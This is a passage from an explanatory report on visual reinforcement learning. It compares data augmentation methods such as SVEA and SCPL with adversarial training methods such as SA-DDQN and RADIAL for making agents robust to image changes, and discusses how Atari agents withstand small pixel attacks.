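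Augmentation and adversarial training both teach an agent to respond the same way to an image and its altered copy. SVEA, an augmentation method, trains the agent to give both images the same value, while SA-DDQN, an adversarial method, trains it to prefer the same action on both. Augmentation samples altered images at random from a wide range of visible changes, while adversarial training looks for the worst case in a tiny range. In Lyu and colleagues' bound, adversarial training can keep ρ small for images within that tiny range, but it does not constrain ρ for a new background.

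The theory behind SA-DDQN does not require perturbations to be tiny. Zhang and colleagues define B(s) as any set of images the attacker is allowed to show, so it could contain every version of a scene with its brightness shifted by up to 20 levels. The worst case is fairly easy to search for because the brightness shift is a single number. Oikarinen and colleagues say that existing techniques could extend RADIAL to rotations and changes of colour or brightness. A set of all possible background videos would be much harder to define or search. KAGE-Bench, where filters such as brightness and contrast did the most damage, would be a good place to test such an extension.

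Recent work on larger visual changes still mostly uses augmentation. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces SCPL, which trains an agent to treat the same regions of an image as relevant before and after the image is altered. According to the paper, earlier methods for finding relevant regions, including MaDi and saliency-guided Q-networks, work on the original images but often perform poorly on altered ones.

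It is also unclear whether augmented agents can resist worst-case noise, since no test of this has come to light. The calculation with 7,056 pixels suggests that random alterations alone would give little protection. But some agents resist small attacks without special training. In experiments by Oikarinen and colleagues, an agent trained with A3C, another standard algorithm, kept its perfect score of 21 in Pong under attacks of up to 3 levels, while DQN fell to −21 under attacks of 1 level. They credit A3C's more random training and a network layer that passes on only the largest value in each small area, which hides many small changes. A fair test of augmentation would therefore have to compare agents that use the same algorithm and network, trained with and without augmentation.
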